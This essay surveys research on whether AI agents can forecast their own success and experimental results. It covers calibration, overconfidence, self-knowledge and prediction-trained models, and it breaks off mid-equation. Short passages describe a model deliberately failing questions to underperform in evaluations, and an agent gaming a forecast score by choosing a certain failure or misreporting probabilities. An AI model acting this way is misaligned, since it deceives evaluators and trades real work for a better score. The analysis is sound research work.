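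In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested a wider range of models, starting with 1,140 short Python tasks. They asked each model for its chance of solving each task in one attempt, and warned that failing after predicting success would have serious consequences. They turned off hidden reasoning so that models couldn't solve the task before predicting the result. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

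Barkan and colleagues then had ten models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each. The agent estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem after every call, and again after submitting. By the end, only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better than they had after the first call, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, had become much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the predictions to improve as agents learned more about the task.

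All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they later solved. It then fell below its starting value as they slowly gained confidence on the other tasks too. For several of them, AUROC improved again when they reflected on the submitted answer. Models that reasoned before each step did no better than those that didn't.

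The estimates rose in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, but Kaddour and colleagues found that they fell for Claude Opus 4.5. Barkan and colleagues had the agent doing the work judge its own progress, with its earlier estimates still in its context. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a separate agent made the estimates from a record of the work. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies whether doing the work caused the optimism.

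On research tasks that require many searches, uncertainty measures seem to predict failure best at the end of a run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several kinds of measure on five models and three benchmarks. All of them predicted failure weakly until 80 to 90% of the way through a run, then improved sharply at completion. Judgements made after the work did better here than in Kaddour and colleagues' study, but waiting until completion saves none of the time or compute spent on a failed run.

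A model may also judge finished work better when it can read a record of how the work was done. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gave models 32 attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks, including the commands and their output, and asked them to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. Choosing at random would have picked a successful attempt 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have picked one 85% of the time. GLM-5.2, a large open model, did so 65% of the time. The models in Kaddour and colleagues' study had no test output to read, which may partly explain why they judged finished work so poorly.

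### Choosing tasks when failure costs money

A forecast of success is most useful if it helps an agent decline work it would get wrong. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in a row to write Python functions. A correct function earned a dollar and a wrong one lost a dollar. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned the result before the next offer. The researchers told the model to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence.

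Half of the contracts were for tasks that every model had solved in advance, and half were for tasks that every model had failed, so a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that can only weakly tell the two kinds of task apart can still make money by being selective. If it accepts half of the contracts and succeeds on 60% of those, it earns an average of $0.5\times(0.6-0.4)=0.10$ dollars per contract offered.

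Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to do this. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it declined more often. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it had not become better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. Several other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but all the models still predicted that they would succeed on more than half of the tasks.

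Overconfidence would also make it harder for a model to hide its abilities. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 test questions but predicts that it can solve all of them. To score 60, it deliberately fails 40 questions and tries to answer the rest correctly. If it picks those 40 at random, it will actually score about 48. Barkan and colleagues think that current models would undershoot their target scores by enough for evaluators to notice.

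### Do stated probabilities guide choices?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. A rational contractor accepts a contract when it estimates that its chance of success is above some threshold, and declines it otherwise. The threshold can depend on the contractor's profit so far, so they grouped the decisions by profit so far and found the threshold that best fitted each model's decisions in each group. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

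They then calculated how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold $p$, a rational agent with profit $w$ is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility $u$ satisfies

$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts contracts only when its estimated chance of success is above 70%. Set $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$. The model is indifferent at 70%, so $0.7+0.3\,u(-1)=0$ and $u(-1)\approx-2.3$. It therefore weights losing a dollar about 2.3 times as heavily as gaining one. A model that maximized average profit would have a threshold of 50%. All the models were risk-averse in this sense.

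Barkan and colleagues count it as further evidence of rationality that each model's utility always rose with profit. But this follows from the calculation. Rearranging the equation gives

$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[u(w)-u(w-1)\big],$$

so if one extra dollar has a positive value, every other dollar must too, whatever the thresholds are (as long as they are above 0 and below 100%). The real evidence is therefore that the thresholds predicted the decisions so well. Even this was easy to achieve for a model that accepted nearly everything, because a threshold below all of its estimates would predict almost every decision. The result means more for models that declined many contracts.

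The models also gave the probability and the decision in the same reply, with the probability first. A model that has written "85%" may then write "yes" because that fits the number. Getting the probability from a separate copy of the model would avoid this. Researchers could also change the written number from 85% to 30% before the model decides. If the decision changed, that would show that the number influences it, at least in that format.

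It is also unclear how Sonnet 3.5 learned. Its acceptance rate fell much more than its stated probabilities did. The model could have kept a fixed threshold for accepting contracts, with most of its estimates just above that threshold, so that a small drop reversed many decisions. Or the failures may have made it more cautious without changing its stated probabilities. Barkan and colleagues set thresholds by profit, not by the number of contracts already offered, so their analysis doesn't separate these explanations.

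Yamin and colleagues found that the probabilities models state are a useful but incomplete guide to what they choose, as did Smolin and Wilder. Barkan and colleagues' results are consistent with this and give good reason to expect that a model which states a high probability of success will also take the job, and that lowering inflated estimates could prevent some bad decisions. The results don't show that an agent uses such an estimate when nobody asks for one.

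### Knowing the task or knowing oneself

An agent can give higher probabilities to the tasks it succeeds at without knowing anything about itself, because some tasks are easier for every agent. To test for self-knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data on trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK), its estimated probability that it knows the answer, was 46% on the questions it got right and 41% on those that only the other model got right. The second model's figures were 48% and 41%. The estimates therefore reflected each model's own abilities, but only slightly.

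Suvarna and colleagues' results include an agent task where this knowledge was missing. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, both predicted an 88% chance of success on a task about authentication over a network connection. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. On another task, GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen predicted 18% and succeeded once.

Repeated attempts at the same task also show whether an agent can tell a good run from a bad one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested untrained Qwen2.5 agents on household tasks in a text simulation. Early in a run, their confidence distinguished successes from failures well across different tasks, with an AUROC of about 0.83. Among attempts at the same task, AUROC at the first step was 0.53 in one set of results and 0.40 in the other, when the attempts had barely begun to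 differ. Over all steps it rose to 0.65 in both sets, but simply lowering the confidence score as the run got longer would have given 0.75 and 0.68.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to predict their own responses more directly. In one test, a model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it predicted which words from a new set had been in its list. The best model, o4-mini, classified 63% of the words correctly. The paper compares this with 50% for guessing, but always answering "no" would also have been right more than half the time, because most of the words were not in the lists. The models predicted "yes" far too often.

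In a second test, models predicted whether they would answer or refuse about 1,000 requests, some of them about crime or other dangerous subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Most models erred mainly by expecting to refuse requests that they then answered. Not every mistake was a failure of self-knowledge, because each model judged for itself whether its reply had answered the request, and a prediction in the wrong format counted as an error.

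In a third test, models ranked four exam questions by how hard they expected to find them. A question counted as harder if the model got it wrong or needed more text to answer it. Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, and smaller ones about 60%. Reasoning models ranked the questions no better than others did (68.3% against 68.7%), although they were better at answering them. The length of an answer varies between attempts, so even a model that estimated its own abilities perfectly would get some pairs wrong.

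### Newer models

Some models released in 2026 have smaller gaps between predicted and actual success than the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study, which overestimated their success by 35 to 77 percentage points before starting work. Suvarna and colleagues had models estimate their chances from the instructions alone, then compared the estimates with the results of up to 32 attempts per task. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points on the TBLite task set and by 15 on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

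But GLM-5.2 succeeded far more often, which left less room to overestimate. A model that completes 73% of its tasks can't overestimate its success by more than 27 points. Dividing each model's overestimate by the largest one possible for that model makes the difference between models much smaller.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Overestimate | Share of the largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
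| GPT-5.2-Codex, SWE-bench Pro | 35% | 35 points | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-bench Pro | 22% | 77 points | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 27% | 37 points | 51% |
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 73% | 13 points | 48% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 15 points | 40% |
| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 55% | 22 points | 49% |
| Tmax-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 24 points | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 42% | 38 points | 66% |
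| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 41 points | 52% |

By this measure, GLM-5.2 is only a little better than two of the three earlier models, and about the same as Tmax-9B, which is a small fraction of its size. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Kaddour and colleagues' estimators could read the code first. GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have got by giving its actual success rate as the prediction for every task.

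One newer model, Claude Opus 5, tends to underestimate its own success. In preliminary experiments, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild programs from their compiled versions and then guess their own scores on hidden tests, from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently guessed too high, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s when the real one was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points.

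The agents guessed their scores after doing the work; they didn't estimate their probability of success. Opus 5's low guesses don't necessarily mean that it is better at assessing its own work. Its reported accuracy was 96.8%, so it had little room to guess too high. An agent that always guessed 85 would look overconfident if it usually scored 65 and underconfident if it usually scored 97. Opus 5 also greatly overestimated its score on one program, the language PHP, where it and Sol both guessed about 70 but scored 7 and 14.5.

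The gap between predicted and actual success has shrunk in some tests, but much of the change could come from agents succeeding more often. A fairer test would give each model tasks at which it succeeds about half the time. If newer models still predicted that they would complete 80% of those tasks, they would still be overconfident.

Agents can be too pessimistic about how long their work will take, whereas people tend to underestimate it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, and most of the forecasts were too long: 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Claude Fable 5.1. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average, but they rose almost in proportion to the actual times, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error.

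## How well models predict the results of experiments

An agent that wrongly predicts its own success may have misjudged the environment or its own abilities. To focus mainly on misjudgments of the environment, researchers can have one agent design an experiment and predict its result, and another agent carry it out.

Kanke tested this in October 2026 with six models and seven new papers on language processing. Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of four copies (two proposers, a critic and a lead). Each time, it read the paper and its code, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments. One provider refused one set of requests, which left 415 experiments. Each experiment had to run on a single GPU within 45 minutes, using open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

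For each experiment, the agent registered one event, defined as a statistic passing a threshold, and could not change it afterwards. It then gave the probability of each event and ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent attempted all five, regardless of rank. The papers were only weeks old, and a search found published equivalents for just two of the experiments, so lookahead bias probably had little effect.

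### Forecasts from the designer and from a fresh copy

The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192. Using the rate at which events occurred for the other six papers as the forecast for every experiment would have scored 0.240, so the agents did about 20% better. Kanke also asked a fresh copy of each model for the same forecasts. The copies saw the paper and the five registrations, but not the code, the literature search or the agent's reasoning, and they did almost as well as the agents.

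| Model | Events that occurred | Brier score, agent | Brier score, fresh copy | Always forecasting the model's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.210 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.206 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
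| Average | 37% | 0.192 | 0.198 | 0.218 |

The baseline in the last column is harder to beat than 0.240 because it uses how often each model's events occurred, which nobody knew in advance. GPT-6 Luna's forecasts were worse than this baseline. Knowing only how demanding each model's events tend to be could account for nearly half of the agents' advantage over the pooled base rate.

On average the agents scored 0.006 better than their fresh copies, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Reading the code and searching the literature may have given the agents little advantage because they put most of what they learned into the registrations, which had to contain enough detail for another agent to run the experiment. The true advantage could still be large enough to be useful, since 0.021 is more than a third of the gap between the agents' score and the base rate's.

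The agents' errors were less one-sided here than when they forecast their own success on coding tasks. Four models overestimated how often their events would occur, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated it. All six models also forecast one another's experiments. The average of their six probabilities scored 0.179, which was better than the agents' forecasts of their own experiments but no better than GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of all the experiments.

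### How thresholds shape the results

The models' events occurred at different rates partly because the models set different kinds of test. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required one end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, while the other four models mostly required only the measured value to pass it. If an experiment finds a gain of 7 percentage points, with an interval from 3 to 11, the event "the gain is above 5 points" has occurred, but "the lower end of the interval is above 5 points" has not.

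A panel of three models judged whether each experiment was sound. In the experiments it judged sound, events occurred in 25% of those by Astra and Sol and 52% of those by Fable and Opus. Across all six models, events occurred in 45% of these experiments that used a plain threshold and 22% of those that used the end of an interval.

The choice of threshold also affects the verdict. The four similar results that got different verdicts in Kanke's study came from tests of whether a model's own prediction errors disrupt its output more than random errors of the same size. Three model reviewers read all four results as evidence that they do, including the one that missed its stricter threshold of 8 points.

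An event that fails to occur is weak evidence that the hypothesis was wrong. Among sound experiments whose event did not occur, the reviewers thought half gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. Among sound experiments whose event did occur, they found the evidence inconclusive in 20%. An agent may give an event a 30% chance because it rates the hypothesis as unlikely, or because it rates the hypothesis as likely but chose a strict test. Asking for a full distribution of the statistic would distinguish the two cases.

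The agents' rankings were less informative than their probabilities. The experiment an agent ranked first was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first matched the auditors' top choice about as often, and in 47% of cases it was also the one the agent ranked first. Agents tended to write down obvious follow-ups first. Experiments ranked first also passed their thresholds more often than those ranked last (47% against 29%), so the rankings may partly reflect which experiments seemed likely to work.

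Models made the judgements of value and soundness, and two of these models were also forecasters in the study. In a small check, the auditors caught 8 of 10 planted defects and raised no false alarms on the originals, but they agreed poorly on whether experiments had followed their registrations. This problem affects the Brier scores less, because a program decided whether each event had occurred.

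### Predicting direction and size

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models how large a result they expected, which a probability of passing a threshold doesn't show. They took eight old competitions from the data-science site Kaggle and started each with a mediocre program. Three models then proposed and implemented changes, such as averaging the predictions of two classifiers instead of using one. Five models saw the current code, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

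Of the 288 ideas, 269 gave usable results. In half of the requests, the researchers asked for a plausible change that would make the score worse, so the data would include many failures. To compare competitions with different scoring systems, they divided each score change by the standard deviation of the actual score changes in that competition, written $\sigma$.

The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, had an $R^2$ of 0.49, meaning its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. It predicted the right direction for 82% of the ideas. About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting "worse" would have been right at most 57% of the time.

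Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When the actual change was $2\sigma$, for example, Opus predicted about $1.2\sigma$ on average. But this comparison groups forecasts by the actual change, which a forecaster doesn't know. Someone using the forecasts needs to know how large a change to expect when a model predicts $1\sigma$, and grouping the forecasts by prediction shows that the models overestimate instead.

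Let $r$ be the correlation between predictions and results, and let $s_p$ and $s_y$ be their standard deviations. The slopes of the two best-fitting lines are

$$b_{\text{prediction on result}}=r\frac{s_p}{s_y},\qquad b_{\text{result on prediction}}=r\frac{s_y}{s_p}.$$

The product of the two slopes is $r^2$, the reported $R^2$. For Opus, the first slope is 0.61, so the second is $0.49/0.61\approx0.80$. When Opus predicted a change of $1\sigma$, the actual change was about $0.8\sigma$ on average. The other four models also predicted changes that were too large on average.

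| Model | $R^2$ | Right direction | Average prediction per $1\sigma$ of actual change | Average actual change per $1\sigma$ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Both columns can be below 1 because large results are partly unexpected, so even an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would predict less than the full size of the largest changes. Its average prediction per $1\sigma$ of actual change would equal its $R^2$, which for Opus would be 0.49 rather than 0.61.

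### Which errors a correction can remove

The same quantities show how much of a model's error comes from predicting the wrong size. If $\bar p$ and $\bar y$ are the average prediction and the average result, the mean squared error is

$$(\bar p-\bar y)^2+(s_p-rs_y)^2+(1-r^2)s_y^2.$$

The first term is a constant bias, and the second is the error from predictions that are too spread out or too close together. Researchers can remove both by fitting a straight line to past forecasts and results. The last term remains because it depends only on the correlation, which doesn't change when the predictions are shifted or stretched.

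With results measured in $\sigma$ and no constant bias, predicting the average change for every idea would give an error of 1. Opus's error would be about 0.54, of which 0.03 comes from predicting changes of the wrong size and 0.51 from not knowing which ideas work better than others. Kimi K3's error would be about 0.92, and correcting the size of its predictions would reduce this only to 0.87.

An agent choosing among ideas mainly needs to rank them correctly. If gains and predictions are normally distributed, the idea a model ranks highest achieves on average $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's gain, with both measured relative to the average idea. That is 70% for Opus and 36% for Kimi. These percentages may be too high for ordinary research, where nobody asks for ideas that make things worse and the candidates are probably more alike.

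Accuracy varied by task. Opus's $R^2$ was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed increasing regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) tenfold, as a change that should lower the score. Opus predicted a fall of $1.29\sigma$, but the score rose by $1\sigma$. With more reasoning, Opus's overall $R^2$ rose from 0.35 to 0.49. The other two strong models also improved, but GLM and Kimi did not.

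Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models made more optimistic predictions about their own ideas. When two models implemented the same idea, the results were usually close, differing by at most $0.25\sigma$ for 58 of 66 ideas. But the researchers ran each idea in the main dataset only once, so some of the unexplained variation may be noise that no forecaster could predict.

### Whether the agent's explanation helps

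Agents often explain why they expect a change to work. If the explanation contains useful information about the experiment, giving it to a forecaster should improve the forecast. Ning and colleagues tested this in 336 cases from three settings: small artificial learning problems, predictions of whether molecules are active in toxicity tests, and ordinary tables of data. In each case, DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted how a planned change would affect performance. It saw a description of the experiment either alone, with the agent's explanation, or with an explanation written for another case.

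When DeepSeek forecast the change in AUROC on the molecules, its average error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the right explanation and 0.0202 with the borrowed one. Both kinds of explanation made repeated forecasts more alike, reducing the average gap between two answers from 0.010 to about 0.004. A model's predictions can therefore become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

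For the molecules, the borrowed explanations were a close match because they were about the same change to the same task, and only the random selection of training data differed. In the artificial problems, they were about a different change. There, the right explanation beat the borrowed one on one of the measures, but its advantage over no explanation was too uncertain to confirm. A misleading borrowed explanation could produce this result by making forecasts worse, even if the right one doesn't improve them.

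In the test on tables of data, a program that extracted specific claims from the explanations left 78 of 144 summaries empty. When Ning and colleagues later gave a smaller DeepSeek model the full text, the average error was 0.0831 with the right explanation and 0.0826 without it.

The smaller model could use an explanation if it was informative. For 40 artificial tasks, the researchers wrote a note on whether the underlying pattern was linear or curved, which largely determines whether adding squared terms will help. The average error fell from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points with a true note and rose to 8.2 with a false one. This suggests that the agents' own explanations added little that the model needed, although the note revealed far more than an agent would normally know.

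The forecasts were weak even without explanations. On the tables of data, DeepSeek predicted the right direction 63.2% of the time, while always predicting an improvement would have been right 62.5% of the time. Its average error was no smaller than if it had always predicted no change. In the artificial problems, 109 of the 111 predictions of direction were for an improvement. DeepSeek may have done worse than Opus, which scored 82%, because it is a weaker forecaster or because it saw summaries of each experiment, while Bansal and colleagues' models read the code.

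DeepSeek's uncertainty was also poorly calibrated. When it was given only the description, its 80% intervals on the tables of data contained the true change about 51% of the time. Adding the extracted claims made the intervals 21% wider on average, but they still contained the true change only 49% of the time. For changes of at least 0.01, the figure was only 24 to 31% across conditions. But selecting cases by the size of the result makes any forecaster look worse, because intervals are most likely to miss surprisingly large results.

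### Other sciences

Studies in other fields suggest that models can often tell which results are more likely but get their size wrong. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, which found that models overestimate the size of effects. The errors in the last column of the table above are in the same direction. A researcher planning a social experiment could correct for this error by shrinking the predicted effect, but would need past experiments to know by how much.

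Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models surpassed human experts on BrainBench, a neuroscience benchmark that tests whether models can predict findings from descriptions of studies. Beating experts is harder than beating chance, but it doesn't show that a model's probabilities are calibrated or that it can predict the size of an effect. Testing on published findings also risks lookahead bias, since a model may have seen the results in training.

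Some evidence from science is unfavourable. Ning and colleagues cite a paper by Sean Wu and colleagues (2026) whose title states its main finding, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. Its benchmark, CUSP, covers the feasibility, mechanisms and timing of scientific advances, and restricts what the model could have known at the time. Timing depends on funding and people's choices, so a model could understand a field's experiments well and still be bad at predicting when a discovery will come.

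### Training a predictor on past runs

Most of the forecasters so far had to rely on general knowledge, but a model can also be trained on the results of earlier experiments. The predictor in *MLE-World* is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 497,056 machine-learning programs and the results of running them. It reads a program, a description of the data, the installed software and the time limit, then predicts the error type (if any), the printed output and the validation score, which is the program's score on data held back from training.

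The researchers tested it on 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks. They compared it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training, and with a rule that copies the result of the most similar program in the training data.

| Prediction | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Copying the nearest program | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output matches in meaning | 41.1% | 28.0% | 77.9% |
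| Error type is right | 57.2% | 41.1% | 86.4% |
| Validation score within 5% | 18.6% | 55.6% | 78.1% |

Copying did badly on printed output because changing one line of a program can cause a different error. It did much better than DeepSeek on the validation score, mostly because programs for the same task tend to get similar scores. Allowing a 5% margin of error also makes the score easier to predict. If every program for a task scores between 0.90 and 0.94, always predicting 0.92 counts as correct but doesn't help in choosing a program.

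Much of the trained model's advantage comes from training on past runs of the same tasks. On three tasks left out of training, its predictions matched the printed output for 53.3% of programs, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek. It also had trouble with facts that aren't visible in the code. It predicted every syntax error but did worst on timeouts, because it had to estimate running time from the size of the model and the data.

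The predictor's confidence is the probability of the first token it writes, which names the error type or indicates no error. If it gives "no error" a probability of 0.55 and a particular error 0.30, its confidence is 0.55. Predictions with higher confidence were more often right, including predictions of the validation score. Confidence therefore helps separate right predictions from wrong ones (discrimination), but the probabilities could still be badly calibrated.

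Discrimination can be enough to decide which experiments to run. An agent used the predicted output when confidence was above a threshold, unless the program seemed to set a new best score. Otherwise, it ran the program. This saved 30 to 40% of the running time, with broadly similar final results. In a separate test, skipping runs by confidence used 19% less running time than skipping them at random, with a similar final result. The researchers chose the thresholds by trying several, so the method didn't depend on good calibration.

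### Giving a model past results to read

Past results can also help without any training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put earlier experiments and their results in the prompt, then asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gain from a new change. Their 2,653 records come from nine projects that trained language models or made them run faster, and took almost 172,000 GPU hours to produce.

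In five of the projects, the researchers compared predictions made with and without records from the same project. They measured how well the predicted and actual rankings matched using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. As a simple baseline, they used nearest neighbours, which averages the results of the most similar past changes.

| Project | Rank correlation, no records | Rank correlation, nearest neighbours | Rank correlation, with records | Average error, without and with records |
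|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small OLMo3 model | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.029 and 0.020 bits per byte |
| Training a diffusion model | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.020 and 0.009 bits per byte |
| Teaching mathematics to a model | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.6 and 0.9 points |
| Training a model to code | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 6.0 and 4.2 points |
| Making a model run faster | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 13.2 and 1.3 tokens per second |

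Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Nearest neighbours beat Opus without records in four of the five projects, so a simple method with local data can be better than a capable model without it. Opus with records had the highest correlation in all five.

On the OLMo3 project, records also mattered more than the choice of model. Thirteen models had correlations from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records did better than the best one without. Without records, raising Opus's reasoning from the lowest to the highest setting increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89.

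### What records from elsewhere add

Records from other projects helped less. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus results from four projects and asked about a fifth, the average correlation across five targets rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Nearest neighbours did much worse with the same records, at 0.36. One reason is that the same change can have different effects in different projects. In the Nanochat project, for instance, the researchers tested a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so nearest neighbours predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Without any records, Opus had predicted that the result would worsen by 0.035.

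Records from other projects could also improve the ranking of changes without making the predicted sizes of their effects much more accurate. For a larger OLMo3 model, the correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.78, but the average error grew from 0.0079 to 0.0086 bits per byte. On Nanochat, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.71, while the average error fell by only 3%. A plausible explanation is that other projects show which kinds of change tend to work, but the size of the gain depends on how good the starting point is.

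A method that ranks changes better overall doesn't always choose better ones. The researchers had each method pick 3 of 16 changes and measured how much worse the best pick was than the best change available. Given records from the same project, Opus reduced this loss by 58% on average. But when the aim was to make a model run faster, the loss was 2.5 tokens per second for Opus and 1.6 for nearest neighbours, even though Opus had the better rank correlation (0.88 against 0.62). Rank correlation depends on the order of all the changes, including poor ones that nobody would run.

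Wang and colleagues asked only for the median expected gain, so their results don't show whether records also improve calibration. A project could improve calibration more directly by storing its past forecasts beside the results and using them to adjust new intervals, as Hobor and colleagues did. The stored forecasts would also show whether predicted gains are usually too large, so that they could be adjusted too. Neither correction would improve the order of the ideas. For that, the model needs to learn something about why some changes work in that project.

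Old records can also become misleading when the ideas change. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose changes that a second model, given 100 past results, predicted would work. At first the predictor chose the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end of training this had fallen to 37%, worse than guessing, because the training had favoured proposals that the predictor overrated. When the researchers regularly ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the results to the records, the predictor was still right 61% of the time. One of the first results they added showed that a change to Nanochat was harmful, though the predictor had predicted it would help. The change's share of Nanochat proposals fell from 30% to 8% during training with this correction, but rose to 79% without it.

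## When the agent that predicts also chooses the action

Scoring rules assume that the forecaster can't influence the result, but an agent usually can, because it chooses the action whose result it predicts. Suppose it has a choice between action A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and action B, which never succeeds. If it forecasts honestly, its expected Brier loss for A is

$$0.6(1-0.6)^2+0.4(0.6)^2=0.24,$$

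and its loss for B is 0. An agent rewarded only for its score would therefore choose B and correctly predict failure. A coding agent could do this by submitting an empty file and giving it no chance of passing the tests.

The Brier score is still proper in the sense that, whichever action the agent takes, an honest forecast scores best. But an honest forecast has an expected loss of $q(1-q)$ for an action that succeeds with probability $q$, so the score favours predictable results, whether good or bad. An action that succeeds 90% of the time scores worse on average than one that is certain to fail. The logarithmic score has the same problem, with an expected loss of 0.67 for A and 0 for B.

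### When the prediction changes the result

A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. Suppose a manager reads an agent's forecasts for its bug fixes and gives the promising ones more of a senior engineer's time. If the agent reports a probability $p$, the chance of success becomes $q=0.3+0.5p$. A report of 60% is self-consistent, because it leads to a 60% chance of success. The expected Brier loss for any report is $q-2pq+p^2$, and substituting $0.3+0.5p$ for $q$ gives

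$$(0.3+0.5p)-(0.6p+p^2)+p^2=0.3-0.1p.$$

The loss falls as the report rises, so the agent does best by claiming certainty.

| Report | Actual chance | Loss from misreporting, $(p-q)^2$ | Loss from uncertainty, $q(1-q)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The exaggerated report is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it still lowers the expected loss because it makes the result more predictable. It also helps the project in this case. For a harder fix with $q=0.1+0.5p$, the self-consistent report is 20% and the loss is $0.1+0.3p$, so the agent does best by reporting 0%. That report lowers the chance of success from 20% to 10%.

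Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this problem for a forecaster that knows how its report affects the outcome and wants the best expected score. They count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the chance of the outcome once the report is made. If that chance changes continuously with the report, there is at least one fixed point. If it also changes by less than the report does (a slope below 1), there is exactly one. They prove that under every strictly proper score, a report that isn't a fixed point sometimes has a higher expected score, even when there is only one fixed point. If the effect of the report on the chance is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 has the best expected score.

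In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

$$q=p-1.5(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Under the Brier score, their losses would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But the AI would get the lowest loss, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which would make the actual chance 94.6%.

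### How far a better score can help

Under the Brier score, the size of the error depends on how strongly the report affects the outcome. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$p-q=q'\left(p-\tfrac12\right),$$

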